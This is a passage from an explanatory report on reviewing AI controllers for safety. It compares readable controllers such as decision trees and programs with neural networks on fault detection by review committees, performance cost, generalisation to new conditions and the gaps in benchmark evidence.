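False alarms matter because a committee could find every planted fault by rejecting everything. The group measure matters because a committee may do worse than its best member. If one engineer notices that the car brakes less at higher speeds but the chair moves on, the committee has missed the fault.

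The controllers should differ only in form, as in the house-price experiments. They can be made this way because software can convert a tree into a neural network that behaves the same except very close to the thresholds. The trees should range from a few leaves to a thousand, to find the size at which people can no longer read them. The faults should include kinds found in practice, such as a branch that never runs or the use of an input that only happens to correlate with the right one.

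One group of committees should get the network with test results and proofs instead of a readable controller. The existing studies gave people only a table of weights, which is a weak comparison because no developer would seek approval with that alone. It would be more useful to a regulator to compare a readable controller with the best file that the developer of an unreadable one could submit. Some committees should get both the readable controller and the proofs, to test whether a proof makes people read less carefully.

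Such a study would be large. Suppose committees find a planted fault 50% of the time with one form of controller and 70% of the time with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 93 committees for each form if every committee reviewed one controller. With five members per committee, that is about 930 qualified people. If each committee reviewed several controllers, the study would need fewer people, but still far more than the 15 to 34 in the studies that compared trees with networks.

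A review body can estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by asking someone outside the committee to plant faults in a copy of a submitted controller. If the reviewers find six of ten planted faults and also three real ones, they are catching about 60%, which suggests that there were about five real faults and that two remain. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it undercounts the remaining faults if the planted ones are easier to spot than the real ones.

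## How much performance readability costs

Reviewers who can read a controller may catch faults that nobody thought to test for, but a readable controller may also perform worse. A committee has little reason to approve a neural network for cruise control if a readable controller drives as safely, but requiring the readable one could cause crashes if it brakes noticeably later.

### A disputed trade-off

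Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument is about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or number of past offences. On such data, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once analysts carefully prepare the inputs. For example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

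Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced.

Other studies have measured a loss of performance. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an interpretable model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) recounts a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models were also slightly less accurate. Interpretable models can also take more work to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026)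 points out that they need a lot of specialist knowledge to match a black box.

In the framing of *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only when no accurate model is interpretable. Whether that is the case can vary by task. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, although some kinds of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy.

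Most of this evidence concerns predictions. A controller's mistake changes the situation it has to deal with afterwards, whereas a wrong prediction about one electricity cable doesn't change the data about the next. We therefore need separate evidence on how much performance controllers lose by being readable.

### Mazes that a tree solves perfectly

A decision tree provably loses no performance on one kind of control task. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) consider a robot that moves one square at a time towards a goal, around box-shaped obstacles. They prove that an oblique decision tree can always choose a shortest route, and that its depth grows no faster than log k + 2^d, where k is the number of obstacles and d is the number of dimensions.

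On a flat floor, the method works like this:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole floor, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the floor into rectangles.
2. Calculate the shortest route to the goal from every point where two lines cross.
3. From any square, at least one shortest route passes through a corner of the rectangle the robot is in. The tree therefore only has to find the rectangle and pick the best of its corners.

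The tree finds the rectangle by halving the list of lines with each question. It then compares the corners by the robot's distance to each one plus that corner's distance from the goal. These comparisons use weighted sums of the robot's coordinates, so the tree has to be oblique.

With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes at most eight comparisons in each of the two directions, and choosing among the four corners takes three more, so the robot can choose its route with at most 19 comparisons.

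Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues treat the policy as interpretable because it is a tree, without checking whether anyone could understand it. The example with 100 obstacles supports this objection. The lines create about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree needs at least one leaf for every rectangle outside the obstacles. A person could follow one decision but not read the whole controller. Adding measurements makes even single decisions long. With ten, a region can have 1,024 corners, and comparing them takes over 1,000 questions.

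The proof also assumes an exact map and a robot whose moves either succeed or leave it in place. Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of error, such as slipping sideways, as an open problem.

### Comparing 40,000 small controllers

Kohler and colleagues measured readability and performance separately so that they could compare forms of controller without assuming that trees are readable. They distilled neural networks that others had trained for 16 tasks into about 40,000 smaller controllers. The tasks were eight classic exercises, four simulated robots and four Atari games, for which the controllers received lists of objects instead of images. The smaller controllers were of 15 kinds: linear rules, ordinary and oblique trees in five sizes each, and MLPs in four sizes, from two layers of two units to two layers of 16.

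Kohler and colleagues used computing time per action to measure how easily a person can follow one decision, and file size in bytes to measure how easily a person can read the whole rule. These measurements mean little if the controllers use ordinary software libraries. A library can multiply a whole table of weights in one fast operation, so a small network and a much larger one can take almost the same time. When the controllers used libraries, those of the same class nearly always got similar scores, even with very different numbers of parameters. The researchers therefore rewrote every controller as plain Python that performs each operation in sequence, much as a person would, and ran them all on the same type of processor. Larger controllers then took longer to run and had larger files.

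No class of controller performed best on every task. MLPs tended to earn the highest returns on the classic exercises, and trees did so on the Atari games. An MLP gave the best balance of performance and readability on both measures for Lunar Lander, and a tree did for Pong. Simpler controllers sometimes did as well as complex ones, or better. On Lunar Lander, controllers could be made more readable up to a point without lowering the return, and in Pong the more complex controllers failed where simpler ones succeeded. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can keep a controller from fitting its training examples too closely.

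None of the controllers solved Seaquest, where the object list contains 180 numbers. This is weak evidence against readable forms in particular, because the MLPs failed too. Every student was small, so a larger tree or network might have succeeded.

Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict the readability scores from properties of each task. The number of inputs was the most useful predictor, with 81% of the total importance for time per action and 36% for file size. This is partly because a linear rule or an MLP uses every input in every decision. A developer can often reduce the number of inputs, so that is a sensible place to start when a controller is too hard to read.

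### When "solved" hides a loss

A controller can solve a task and still perform far below the best network. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, as solved at a return of 3,000, but a network can score almost three times that. Ringer and Tokic report the returns of networks and of the trees they distilled from them, with up to 1,024 leaves per tree:

| Task | Inputs | Network | Tree |
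|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −174 | −207 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot (a two-part swinging arm) | 6 | −84 | −86 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander, engines on or off | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander, adjustable engines | 8 | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

With up to eight inputs, the trees lost little or no return. The gap for the pendulum was small compared with the variation between runs. With 17 inputs, the trees lost about half the return, although the walking robot still passed 1,500 points, Ringer and Tokic's threshold for solving the task.

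The number of inputs is probably not the only reason. Both of these robots have six joints that need finely graded commands at every step, and a tree with a fixed action at each leaf can only switch between the commands it has stored. In Mania and colleagues' comparison, a linear rule scored higher than a neural network on the walker. If a committee is told that a readable controller loses half the return, it should therefore ask which readable forms the developer tried.

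### Surrogates for games and a lunar lander

Qian and colleagues compared three simple forms of surrogate. Their method, ReShap, is based on an earlier one called SILVER. SILVER scores how much each input contributed to a decision using Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team. It then groups states with similar scores, finds points on the borders between groups, and fits a linear formula to those points. It was designed for tasks with two actions and a few named inputs.

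Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER to tasks with more actions by labeling each border point with the action the network would take there. For Ms. Pac-Man, they fitted their surrogates to 36 points, one for each pair of the game's nine actions, which is very little data about a whole game. ReShap instead uses every state that the network visits in 1,000 games. It still calculates Shapley values, but only to help explain the result.

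The table shows how much of the network's return each surrogate kept. PPO, DQN and A2C are the methods that trained the networks.

| Task and network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
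| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table omits the A2C networks for the two Atari games because they always chose the same action, which any surrogate can copy.

Trees and logistic regression kept most of the network's return in most cases. The lander percentages are harder to interpret because its returns can be negative. A crash that scores −200 is −100% of the network's return if the network scores 200, but −400% if it scores 50. The extreme figures for A2C and DQN may therefore partly reflect weak networks.

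The failure of linear regression is not a verdict on linear controllers. Logistic regression, as used here, also calculates a weighted sum for each action and picks the highest, like the MountainCar rule. Linear regression calculates a single sum and rounds it to the number of an action: 0 for no engine, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right. This treats the main engine as something halfway between left and right. With all other readings at zero, the formula for the PPO lander is

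action = 1.81 + 4.57 × rotation speed

At a rotation speed of −0.2, the result is 0.9, which rounds to 1, the left engine. At 0.2, the result is 2.7, which rounds to 3, the right engine. At zero, the result rounds to 2, so the craft fires its main engine even though it is neither turning nor falling.

The Atari surrogates are also less readable than their tree form suggests. Their inputs have no names, and the printed trees stop after three levels. The returns come from the full trees, so a reviewer who read the printed ones would not be reading the controllers that produced those scores.

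### How small errors build up

Qian and colleagues attribute the lander's crashes to errors at each step that accumulate over a run. Suppose a surrogate for a cruise controller always accelerates the car by 0.1 metres per second squared too much. After one second, the car is 5 centimetres too far forward. If nothing corrects the error, it is 20 metres too far forward after 20 seconds, because the extra speed keeps growing.

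The same error does little harm if the rest of the rule responds to its effects. In the cruise-control formula with both gains at 0.5, a gap that is 20 centimetres too short reduces the acceleration by 0.1, which cancels the error. The controller therefore settles 20 centimetres too close behind a car moving at constant speed.

A surrogate's performance depends on which errors it makes and whether it can recover from them, as well as how many it makes. For the DQN lander, the tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and kept 45.6% of the network's return. Logistic regression agreed in only 73% of states but earned nearly twice the network's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary check.

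Some of the loss may come from how the surrogates were trained. ReShap records only the states that the network visits, so it shares the weakness of behaviour cloning that DAgger corrects. Paleja and colleagues' trees, which learned the lander task directly, matched a large network. A developer who blames a poor result on the readable form should therefore show that a better training method did not help.

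### Do programs cope better with new conditions?

Supporters of programmatic controllers often argue that programs generalise better than neural networks, meaning that they keep working in conditions that differ from their training. If this were generally true, a readable controller might be worth choosing even if it scored lower under the training conditions. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined the experiments behind this claim and found that the comparisons had often put the networks at a disadvantage.

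In one of these experiments, programs and networks learned to drive a simulated racing car on one track and then drove on others. The networks were faster on the training tracks but crashed on every new one. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. The researchers halved the reward for forward speed, left the penalties for drifting from the centre of the track unchanged, and trained new networks. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds.

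| Track | Program | Original networks | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48, 76% succeeded |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54, 69% succeeded |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13, all succeeded |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46, all succeeded |

Most of the cautious networks completed the new tracks, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program. But the table's success rates count only networks that had learned to complete their training track, so training was much less reliable than the table suggests. On G-Track-1, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the track, and on Aalborg, 4 of 15 did.

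Another experiment used small grid worlds for training and 100-by-100 grids for testing. The programs could sense only the neighbouring squares, while the original networks saw the entire grid and failed almost completely on the large ones. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the programs' limited view, plus its own last action. It scored perfectly on four of the five large tasks, compared with two for the programs. The limited view gave the network fewer chances to learn patterns that held only on small grids.

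Neither the programs nor the networks did well at leaving a tight parking space. In spaces tighter than those used for training, the programs succeeded in 16% of attempts and the networks in 18%. Two of the 30 programs solved every test, but none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on tasks that need an organised memory. They built a maze with few walls, where a robot can't rely on following a wall and has to remember where it has been. A language model wrote a standard search algorithm that solved mazes of any size, while networks with memory scored about 0.1 out of 1 even on the small training mazes. However, the algorithm assumes the robot can jump between distant squares, so it could plan a route on a map but could not drive a real robot through an unknown building.

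One practical advantage of a program is that developers can adjust its constants when conditions change, without changing its structure. Ahmed and colleagues tested three programs for Flappy Bird, a game of steering a bird through gaps between pipes, under eight changes to the game. All three programs survived the full test without adjustment when gravity or drag increased or the gap became narrower. In five cases, a program failed under a change. New constants restored full survival in three cases and helped in the other two. When gravity pulled upwards, new constants were not enough because the program needed different logic.

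A committee should therefore not accept readability as evidence that a controller will cope with new conditions. Marton and colleagues' readable tree also got stuck when its goal moved. The committee can ask for any controller to be tested in changed conditions, and it can ask whether a neural network needs all its inputs.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all of these results come from games and simulators, which rarely include worn valves, delayed sensors or operators who intervene. This could distort the comparison in either direction. A network may learn to exploit details that exist only in the simulator, as may have happened with the network that barely moved Raffin and colleagues' real robot. A real plant may also behave in ways too complicated for a short formula to capture. Developers can find out which performs better only by testing both on the plant itself, with a guard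 if necessary.

Average returns also give little information about rare events. Suppose one controller scores 99 points in every run, and another scores 100 in 99 runs out of 100 but crashes and scores 0 in the other. Both average 99 points, but a safety committee would treat them very differently. Kohler and colleagues ran each of their final controllers for 100 episodes, which is plenty for estimating an average. But a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without failing. A readable controller with a 5% lower average return might prevent such a failure or cause one, and the published scores would not show which.

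The largest gap in the evidence is for tasks controlled from camera images. Kohler et al. and Ahmed et al. gave their Atari controllers ready-made lists of objects, and ReShap used a neural network to process the images. These results therefore don't show how much performance a controller loses when every step from image to action is readable.

In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that play games using only the pixels on the screen. The model could test and revise each program in up to eight one-minute attempts, and the finished program then played without the model. Across 170 tasks in 34 games, the programs made 47.8% of the possible progress on average, compared with 30.9% for a two-billion-parameter neural network that chose its actions during play.

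The comparison favours the programs somewhat, because each program's score is the best of up to eight attempts, while the network had one longer attempt. Speed also matters, because the games continue while the controller is calculating. A program can often respond to a new image within a fifth of a second, but the network has to plan several seconds ahead. *AutoHarness* (2026) tested programs on 16 text games, where a large language model that could reason at length did slightly better than the programs, winning five games, losing three and tying eight.

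Game screens are much easier to interpret than camera images. A snake in a computer game always has the same colours and moves on a grid, while a pedestrian can be half hidden behind a van in the rain. Qiu and colleagues also let the programs call ready-made image-processing services, which a reviewer would have to examine separately. Their results weaken the claim that a controller always needs a neural network to handle image input, but they don't show that a readable program could drive a car from its cameras.
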